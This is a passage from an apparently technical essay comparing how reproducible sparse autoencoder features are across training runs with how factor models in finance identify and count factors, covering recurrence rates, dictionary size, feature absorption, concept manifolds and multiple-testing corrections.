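Still, similar directions do not guarantee similar features. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. They also consider a feature's effect on the model's output, which depends on both its direction and its activity. If the later layers were linear, the similarity of two features' effects would be the similarity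 of their activity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers had transformed them. An activity similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.5 would give 0.45.

Suvorikova and colleagues' method lets a feature have several partial counterparts. Suppose that one run has a French feature and another has two, one for French legal text and one for all other French text. The legal feature accounts for 30 percent of the original feature's energy, meaning its average squared strength, and the other accounts for 70 percent. Judged by activity, their similarities to the original are about 0.55 (√0.3) and 0.84 (√0.7), so a one-to-one rule with a threshold of 0.7 would match only the non-legal feature and count the legal one as new. In a simplified model of such a split, the method assigns 30 percent of the French feature to the legal feature and 70 percent to the other.

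For researchers who want to edit a model, a feature's effect on the output matters most. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched feature pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many have similar directions. On DINOv2, a larger share of these pairs passed the test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### How many features recur

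Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30 percent.

They then compared nine runs on Pythia. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 percent of the features in a run would be missing from all eight others. The actual figure was about 35 percent, so some features recur often and many others hardly ever do. At least one of the one-off features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the feature's activity. The most similar feature available in the other run had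 a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose writing direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They found that 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. The remaining 38 percent were in between.

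On average, a feature reappeared in any one other run about 75 percent of the time, the number to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30 and 42 percent. The gap is less surprising given that Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the reading directions, used smaller dictionaries and studied a different model.

The set-up can make a large difference even for one layer of one model. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds, as did Jedryszek and Crook (2026) in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*.

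| Study | Model and number of features | Active at a time | Requirement | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Not compared here | Match in one other run, both directions | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | 64 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | 64 | Match in both other runs | 64% |
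| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | 256 | Match in both other runs | 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | 40 to 320 | Similar writing direction in another run | Under 10% |

In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 256 features active at a time, most features were dead, meaning they never became active, and only about 16 percent of the live ones were stable. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large as Lim and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Training length may matter too. With 64 features active at a time, 15 percent of the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable were stable after training on 50 million tokens, compared with 76 percent after a billion.

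*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that often fewer than half of features persist across random seeds, although broader groups of related features may be more stable. That is a fair summary, but the table suggests that no single percentage describes SAEs in general.

A high average similarity can also hide poorly matched features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency and show that TopK SAEs can reach an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This is a different measure from the 30 and 42 percent figures, so they can't be compared directly. If 60 percent of features had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40 percent of features would still fail the usual threshold.

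More training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount. They also found some unstable features in most of their other comparisons, from under 1 percent in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47 percent in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M.

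### What the unstable features contribute

To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of them to zero. Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing unstable features barely reduced the variance the SAE explained and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions when the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

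A language model also labeled the unstable and stable features differently. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of its labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar expressions.

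These results are reassuring for someone who wants a summary of what a layer represents, but less so for an auditor. Explained variance and average prediction error give little weight to anything rare, so an unstable feature could track a rare but dangerous behaviour and hardly affect either measure.

### Subspaces that recur without their axes

An unstable feature may be missing from another run because that run has no features in the same region of activation space, or because it divides the region along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. A run's unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. The main directions of one run's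 unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as they captured that run's own.

These subspaces are large, however, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. One with 500 of the 768 dimensions would contain 65 percent of the squared length of a random direction on average. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run and then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was roughly 0.7 in both runs, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable.

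They built artificial data to test whether this mechanism could cause instability. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, each at strength 1. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 features almost every time. A feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

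This result resembles the factor model, where the space can be recovered but the axes cannot. It also fits the theory of unique codes, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Here, however, the data contain information about the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted the contribution of all the other features, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were considerably closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were, an improvement that no method could achieve for a normal factor model.

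The clustering relied on knowing that there were 20 features, so it is not yet a practical remedy. When Gerasimov and colleagues put the improved directions into the SAE and retrained only its encoder, reconstruction did not improve, which suggests that training missed the features because its objective did little to favor the true axes. They accept that the artificial data show only that this mechanism is enough to make features unstable, and that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

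Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur, and that crowding was the best single predictor of stability. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to rotate. Crowded features have more chances of a lucky match, but the matched features were active on the same tokens, and this agreement was closest in the most crowded regions. Crowding by itself therefore does not make a feature ambiguous. This does not fit the simplest version of the account above, but it is compatible with the earlier finding, because features can share a subspace of several hundred dimensions without any of them being close neighbours.

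Given one stable and one unstable feature, a simple classifier picked out the stable one 87 percent of the time, using six statistics from a single run, including crowding and average strength. A researcher who cannot train many SAEs could use such a classifier to flag doubtful features, although someone must train several SAEs once to fit it.

### Remedies and their costs

SAE designs differ in stability, and the more stable ones often reconstruct less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

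| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1 design has almost no unstable features but leaves 17 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 11 percent for TopK at a similar sparsity. A design can still be more stable than TopK without explaining less variance. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 designs more stable than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse in their settings. Differences in the number of dead features may explain part of this disagreement.

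Another approach is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard tests of interpretability and slightly worse on two others. The method needs extra training runs, though a modest number was enough. It also discards features that only a few runs find, some of which may be real but rare. During the brief training, some of the retained features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

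Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. The share of live features that met a strict test of recurrence across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, but about 90 percent of the features died. In one comparison, the penalty left 1,699 live features out of 16,384, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Most of the rise in the share came from removing features that did not recur. The penalty may still be worthwhile, since attempts to steer the model with a surviving feature that had a valid label succeeded 13 percent of the time, against 6 percent without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would give much of the same benefit.

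A third remedy anchors the features to the data. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, or of representative points among them, so training cannot move a direction outside the region the data occupy. The method seemed to make vision-model dictionaries much more stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that most of this stability came from something other than the anchoring.

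### When agreement has a common cause

In the original comparisons, every anchored SAE started from the same dictionary of cluster centres from the data, so two runs were identical before training and stayed close. Brzozowski and Chung instead trained anchored SAEs from random starting points on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between a feature and its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs it was about 0.17, so anchoring made the runs converge more slowly.

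Two dictionaries can also look alike merely because the vectors in both point towards the average activation. The activations all share a large common component, which gave the cluster centres an average cosine of 0.36 with one another. Subtracting the average activation reduced this to 0.002.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, meaning that runs with different starting points move towards each other during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data favour a common answer. Ordinary TopK SAEs show substantial stabilisation.

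Other shared choices may still inflate the recurrence rates. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their runs easier to match, but none of these studies tested by how much. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features across layers in that collection, and the shared seed may account for some of their success.

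Changing the seed and the order of the text would not change the training objective. If that objective favours mixed features, as the L1 penalty does when French and legal text often appear together, every run could find the same mixture, whether or not the network uses it. Finding a feature again after changing the SAE design or training text is therefore a harder test than finding it again across 95 changes of seed.

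Failure to recur is also ambiguous. Two very different dictionaries cannot both be the complete list of a network's features, as Nelson and colleagues say, but the individual features in both could be genuine. If a network had 100,000 features and each SAE had room for a random 30,000 of them, two runs would share only about 30 percent of their features, even though every feature in both was real. Limited room does not seem to be the whole explanation, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they quadrupled the size of the dictionary. The share of unstable features fell from 22 to 9 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

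## Whether there is a right number and size of units

A feature that reappears in every training run may still be too coarse, too fine or the wrong shape. Every run of a small SAE might return one feature for animals, while every run of a larger one returns separate features for dogs and cats, and repetition alone is not enough to determine which set is right. The number of units is easier to study in factor models, because rotation does not change the number of dimensions, so an analyst can try to count the factors before choosing axes.

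### Counting factors from eigenvalues

Analysts usually count factors by looking at eigenvalues, the variances that the principal components contribute. This works, as Bai and Ng (2020) explain in *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, because the true eigenvalue of a factor that affects most assets keeps growing as the number of assets grows, while the true eigenvalues of the noise stay below a fixed bound. In the oldest method, Raymond Cattell's scree plot of 1966, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order of size and looks for the point where the slope changes.

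More formal rules set a threshold. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) counts the eigenvalues larger than any that pure noise would normally produce. For N assets with unit variance over T periods, that limit is about (1 + √(N/T))². Bai and Ng's criterion of 2002 instead picks the number of factors k that minimises

log SSR(k) + k × g(N, T)

where SSR(k) is the sum of squared returns that k factors leave unexplained and g is a charge for each extra factor. One version of the charge is (N + T)/(NT) × log(NT/(N + T)). A third rule looks for the largest ratio between one eigenvalue and the next.

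Suppose an analyst has 1,000 days of returns on 500 stocks, each with a noise variance of 1. The largest eigenvalues are 150, 20, 15 and 6.6, and the rest are 2.9 or less.

| Rule | When a factor counts | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limit | Its eigenvalue exceeds 2.91 | 4 |
| Bai and Ng's criterion | It removes at least 1.7% of the remaining variance | 3 |
| Largest ratio | It comes before the biggest proportional drop | 1 |

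A local factor that affected 20 stocks with loadings of 0.5 would produce the fourth eigenvalue. If a factor affected only five stocks with loadings of 0.3, its eigenvalue would be indistinguishable from those of the noise. The analyst would need about 2,470 days of data, or ten years, before that eigenvalue began to stand out.

*Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors in short panels* (2022) defines a weak factor in much this way, as one with an eigenvalue on the same scale as the estimation error. Bai and Ng's *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021) measures strength by how fast the sum of a factor's squared loadings grows with the number of assets, N. The sum grows in proportion to N^α, where α is 1 for a factor that affects every stock and 0.5 for one that affects about √N of them. Given enough periods, principal components still recover the factors whenever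 α is above zero, but more slowly when it is below 1. If α is zero, they fail no matter how many assets there are.

When some factors are weak, the number found can depend on the method. In simulations with one strong and three weak factors, the method in *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition* (2026) found the right number with about 400 assets. Methods that used only eigenvalues needed many more, and one failed even with 800. *Weight-calibrated estimation for factor models of high-dimensional time series* (2025) applied two related methods to daily returns on S&P 500 stocks. One found two strong factors and one weak one, while the other found one strong and three weak.

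More data would settle some of these disagreements, but part of the problem is definitional. The theory allows noise to be slightly correlated between stocks, so when five stocks move together, an analyst can attribute it to a weak factor or to correlated noise. The usual distinction depends on what would happen if many more stocks like them existed, so in a market with 500 stocks there may be no fact that decides which explanation is right.

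### Few characteristics or a few mixtures

Asset pricing researchers ask instead how many factors the SDF needs. The answer also depends on rotation, because the SDF for the banks and miners with equal premia needed two factors on one set of axes and only one on the other.

Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018), in *Shrinking the Cross Section*, examined this on a large scale. They built 50 factors, each from one company characteristic that earlier studies had linked to average returns, and wrote the SDF as

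M = 1 − b₁(F₁ − E[F₁]) − … − b₅₀(F₅₀ − E[F₅₀])

They then asked how many of the coefficients b could be zero. Estimating 50 coefficients freely fits past returns well but predicts future returns badly, so they used two penalties. An L2 penalty, on the squared coefficients, shrinks them all towards zero, most strongly for components with little variance. An L1 penalty, as in an SAE, sets some of them exactly to zero. They judged each combination of the two penalties by how well it explained average returns in data they had left out of the estimation.

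On daily returns from 1973 to 2017, the best model explained about 30 percent of the differences in average returns in the held-out data. Ten characteristic factors explained less than a third as much. When Kozak and colleagues replaced the 50 factors with their principal components, two components reached about two-thirds of the maximum and ten reached nearly all of it. They found the same contrast with 80 factors built mostly from financial ratios, and with more than a thousand powers and products of the characteristics.

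Rotating the axes can change an L1 penalty but not an L2 penalty. In the bank and mining example, the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.3 on the industry axes and 0.424 and 0 on the market and spread axes. Their squares add up to 0.18 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same. Their absolute values add up to 0.6 on the industry axes and 0.424 on the market and spread axes, so an L1 penalty favours the market and spread axes. Whether an SDF is sparse therefore depends on the axes as well as the SDF.

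The result is informative because principal components are chosen by variance, without using average returns. A short list of factors would not be informative by itself, since an analyst can always find axes on which a single factor prices everything, as the earlier sections showed. The result supports the argument that large differences in expected returns persist mainly in components with large variances. It does not mean that investors can ignore most characteristics, because each component is a mixture of all 50 factors.

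The number of factors needed also depends on the assets being priced. For the 25 portfolios that Fama and French sorted by size and value, a few of the portfolios were enough to price the whole set, and so was one principal component. These portfolios differ in only two characteristics, so a model that prices them may fail on other assets.

### At least forty factors, or three

He, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *No Sparsity in Asset Pricing*, tested whether a short list of characteristic factors could be enough, without having to specify the list. They used 153 factors to explain the monthly US returns, from 1974 to 2023, of 49 industry portfolios and 49 portfolios of companies grouped arbitrarily by code number. They first removed the market's influence from both the factors and the portfolios.

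To run the test, they regress each portfolio on all 153 factors, combine each factor's 49 loadings into a score for how far they are from zero, and average the scores. They cap each score before averaging so that a few very strong factors cannot dominate. For example, if irrelevant factors score 1 and the cap is 3, ten relevant factors could raise the average to at most 1.13, and an average of 1.5 would require at least 39 relevant factors. The actual test also allows for sampling error.

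With the full 50 years of data, He and colleagues rejected every number of factors up to 105. In each of three 25-year periods, they rejected every number up to 40. They conclude that models with fewer than ten factors are inadequate and that the search for better ones will probably fail. In their simulations with 25 years of highly correlated factors, the test rejected true models of five or six factors too often, but not when the hypothesis allowed for about 15, so the rejection of 40 looks safer than the rejection of five.

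The practical gains are smaller than one would expect from these numbers. A model with many factors had an average pricing error of 0.11 percent a month on the industry portfolios, compared with 0.15 percent for models with six. The six-factor models contained the market and five factors drawn at random, so a well-chosen short list would presumably have done better.

A paper from November 2026 seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo*, compressed 152 characteristics into eight "synthetic factors" and then into three. Their model predicts a stock's return as

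Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ_Q(s_Q), where s_q = φ_q1(z₁) + φ_q2(z₂) + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the company's characteristics, including versions that vary with economic conditions. The model learns the functions φ and Φ from data, and they can be curves. Each synthetic factor s_q is thus a score for one company, not a factor in the usual sense.

Liu and colleagues chose eight scores using data up to 1986, then forecast returns from 1987 to 2023. An equally weighted portfolio that bought the stocks with the highest forecast returns and sold those with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 1.68 with all eight scores and 1.78 with the leading three. A statistical comparison gave the first two scores a 100 percent probability of belonging in the model, the third 63 percent, and the others between 12 and 30 percent. Liu and colleagues selected the three using the whole evaluation period, so their advantage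 over all eight is not an out-of-sample result. Support for the third score also varied over time.

They report that the three scores remove the average return that six standard factors leave unexplained. The estimate of that return fell from 0.54 to 0.14 percent a month and was no longer significant. But its standard error rose from about 0.19 to 0.64, so the test could have missed an unexplained return as large as the original. Combining the scores into a single forecast gives better evidence, with an estimate of 0.05 percent and a standard error of about 0.25.

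Even three is partly a result of the model's form. If the outer functions Φ are straight lines, the forecast becomes one sum of separate functions of the characteristics, so a single score can produce it. With this restriction, Liu and colleagues kept about four-fifths of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio over a model based on three principal components.

These studies can all be right because they count different things.

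| Study | What it counts | What the units have to explain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozak and colleagues | Characteristic factors in the SDF | Average returns on 50 portfolios | Most of the 50 |
| Kozak and colleagues | Principal components in the SDF | The same | 2 to 10 |
| He and colleagues | Characteristic factors with non-zero loadings | Movements of 49 portfolios | More than 40 |
| Liu and colleagues | Nonlinear scores | Returns on individual stocks | 3 to 8 |

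Suppose a single hidden factor moves all returns and 100 published factors each measure it with independent error. The best estimate of the hidden factor is an average of all 100, so a regression on the published factors gives every one of them a small non-zero loading. The regression therefore uses 100 published factors but only one mixture of them. The model in He and colleagues' paper also uses mixtures, combining the market with seven principal components of the 100 most relevant factors. Liu and colleagues likewise found that no theme among the characteristics supplied more than about 13 percent of any of the three leading scores. Both papers therefore contradict the idea that a few characteristics matter and the rest are redundant, but a few mixtures might still be enough.

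### What a larger dictionary adds

The user of an SAE sets the number of features before training and has no eigenvalues to guide the choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size might still be right. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their experiments concern completeness and atomicity.

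Anthropic had earlier found that features split as dictionaries grow. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, which responded to letters, digits and encoded text within base64. If splitting were the only change, a small dictionary would cover the same things as a large one in less detail, and researchers could choose whichever size they preferred.

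To find out whether larger dictionaries also contain something new, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then moved features from one SAE to another, which they call stitching:

1. For each feature of the larger SAE, they find the most similar writing direction in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, they class the feature as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
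3. If it is higher, they class it as a reconstruction feature, because the smaller SAE already has something similar. They link it to its counterparts and swap whole groups of linked features.

Adding a novel feature usually reduced the reconstruction error. Adding a reconstruction feature without removing its counterpart usually increased it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues turned an SAE with 768 features into one with 12,288 by repeatedly adding novel features and replacing existing features with their reconstruction counterparts. Both kinds of change lowered the error on average.

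Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had therefore missed information, not just represented it more coarsely.

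Size may not be the only reason a larger SAE has features that a smaller one lacks, since two SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds also each have features that the other lacks. Stitching two SAEs of the same size together would show how much of the novelty comes from size. Either way, the smaller SAE's dictionary is incomplete. None of the eight sizes looked complete, because the error was still falling between the two largest.

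### Features made of other features

Some features of the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity rule favours this, as it did for French legal text, even if colour and shape vary independently.

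To test whether features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the writing directions of the first SAE instead of on activations. The first was a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features, with an average of four active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-features for a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

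In a test on 1,000 features, a language model was given descriptions of a feature's active meta-features and picked the original feature from five candidates correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced them with their nearest equivalents from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. Features of a large dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from those of a small one.

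The meta-SAE decomposed the directions only partly, explaining 55 percent of their variance. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain roughly 5 percent of another random direction. The remaining 45 percent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The test with five candidates would not detect this loss, because the four alternatives were random features and few of them would have been about physicists.

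Being able to divide a direction also doesn't show that the network treats it as several units. Later layers might respond to the Einstein direction in ways they don't respond to any of its parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

Features produced by splitting or combination still do what their labels suggest, but feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, leaves a general feature with unexpected gaps. For instance, a feature for words that begin with S may be active on nearly all such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" encodes that information instead.

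The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "begins with S" and "means short" have perpendicular directions of unit length, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Using two separate features gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the word equally well with a penalty of 1.41, provided that the general S feature stays off. The network still represents the first letter of "short", but someone who relied on the S feature would conclude that it doesn't.

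Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. For example, the first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000, and training minimises the total error. If the S feature is in the first group and the "short" feature is in the last, the first group has to represent "short" without the "short" feature. Leaving the S feature off would raise the first group's squared error on that word from 1 to 2, so training no longer favours leaving it off.

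Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. The design makes the choice of size less important, because a user can read the general features from the first group and the specific ones from the later groups. But someone still has to choose the group sizes, and different choices could put the boundary between general and specific features in different places.

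### Concepts that fill a curve or a surface

All these designs assume that concepts are directions, but some concepts vary along curves or surfaces, called manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied activations in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as days, years, temperatures and colours. Days of the week again formed a loop, while colours lay on a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday also changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

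Many different sets of directions can describe a circle equally well. Suppose hues are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE represents them with three directions 120 degrees apart. Each hue is a non-negative mixture of the two nearest directions. Rotating all three directions by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction nor the average L1 penalty, so within this plane the SAE has the same exact rotational symmetry as the factor model.

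The circle does not determine the number of features either. The average penalty keeps falling as evenly spaced directions are added, from 1.65 with three to 1.27 with four and 1.02 with twelve. The number of features the SAE uses for hue therefore depends on how many are not needed for other concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

| Way | What the features do |
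|---|---|
| Capture | A small fixed group spans the whole shape and is active everywhere on it |
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own patch, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many features overlap, and no small group is enough |

In tests on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other known shapes, capture worked best when SAEs had about four active features, and with many more they moved into dilution. Five SAE designs trained on Llama, including Matryoshka SAEs, needed on average many more features than a shape had dimensions, which is the sign of dilution. Among the features for calendar years, many responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Learning several sizes at once, as Matryoshka SAEs do, therefore does not seem to solve the problem of shape.

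The finding offers another explanation for features that change from run to run. Two SAEs could divide the same circle at different points, and both would be right. This fits the evidence that runs can share a subspace without sharing its axes. However, Bhalla and colleagues use geometry to argue for this explanation, and their main experiments compare designs and sparsity levels, not seeds. The explanation also applies best to concepts that vary continuously, and is less clearly relevant to a feature for words that begin with "Tro".

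Bhalla and colleagues propose to treat the whole shape as the unit and to find it by grouping features. They look for pairs of features that are active together more or less often than their other relationships would predict. Grouping features by similar direction works poorly, because features that cover distant parts of a circle can point in quite different directions. Without labels, their method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group that nobody had looked for, concerning how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

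Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, because many features respond to several things and blur the groups. Grouping also raises again the question of how large a unit should be. Hue and lightness could be two concepts or two coordinates of one surface. If people often mention certain colours with certain shapes, a statistical grouping might join those colours and shapes as well.

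## Whether a plausible factor or feature can be an artefact

A factor or feature can be an artefact of luck or of the method that found it, even if it has a convincing explanation and a good score. The usual evidence for a factor is an economic story and a statistically significant premium. For an SAE feature, it is a label and a score for how well the label predicts when the feature is active. But in Giglio and Xiu's two-pass regressions, three of four series with no plausible link to the stock market had significant premia, and a language model labelled random directions in cryptocurrency returns as confidently as learned features. Researchers disagree about how common such mistakes are and which checks catch them.

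### Searching through many factors

Researchers judge whether a factor's average return could be luck by its t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. If the true average is zero, the t-statistic falls outside ±1.96 in only 5 percent of samples, and researchers conventionally call a result outside that range significant. This convention suits a single test. If someone tests 20 independent factors whose true average returns are all zero, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 factors, it is 99.4 percent.

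The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02. *Taming the Option Factor Zoo* (Walter, Zimmer and Ulrich, 2026) applied the correction to 20 factors built from option prices, testing whether each one contributed to the SDF beyond 160 existing stock factors. Eight passed at 1.96 and four at 3.02. If none of the 20 contributed anything, about one should have passed at 1.96 and probably none at 3.02.

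However, Walter and colleagues had used the same data to choose the 20 factors from 137 candidates. They based the choice on how closely each candidate moved with the average test portfolio, which is different from the property they tested later but related to it. A Bonferroni correction for all 137 candidates would raise the hurdle to about 3.56, but that would be too strict because many of them are near copies of one another.

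Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, ask what significance threshold a factor should have to meet, given how many factors have been proposed. They illustrate three corrections for multiple testing with ten factors that all pass the ordinary test. Each correction sets a limit on the p-value, the probability that a worthless factor would produce a t-statistic at least as large as the one observed.

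- Bonferroni uses the same limit for every factor.
- Holm's correction starts with the smallest p-value, relaxes the limit at each step, and stops at the first failure.
- The correction of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY) accepts every factor up to the last one in the ranking that meets its limit.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5 percent, while BHY controls the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted factors. In the example, the two smallest p-values are close to zero and pass easily. The table shows the next five.

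| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BHY limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.71% | 0.68% |
| 5 | 0.84% | 0.50% | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 6 | 0.85% | 0.50% | 1.00% | 1.02% |
| 7 | 1.28% | 0.50% | 1.25% | 1.19% |

Bonferroni accepts three factors, Holm four and BHY six. Holm rejects the sixth factor, although its p-value is below the limit, because the fifth has already failed.

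For the 316 factors that Harvey and colleagues collected, the t-statistic hurdles were 3.78 with Bonferroni, 3.64 with Holm and 3.39 with BHY (allowing 1 percent of discoveries to be false). They estimated that 71 percent of all factors tried were never published, and accounting for these raises the hurdles to 4.01, 3.96 and 3.68. They recommend a t-statistic above 3 for a new factor, but a lower hurdle for one that comes from theory. For a factor with a volatility of 10 percent a year and 50 years of data, raising the hurdle from 1.96 to 3 raises the necessary average return from 2.8 to 4.2 percent a year. The market, value and momentum factors passed all three corrections, but the size factor passed none.

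Harvey and colleagues conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". An early version of *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017) reports that the published version of Harvey and colleagues' study classed between 80 and 158 of 296 significant factors as false discoveries, depending on the correction. Only the top of that range is more than half, although unpublished tests could push the true number higher. A factor that fails the corrected test may also be real, with too little data to prove it.

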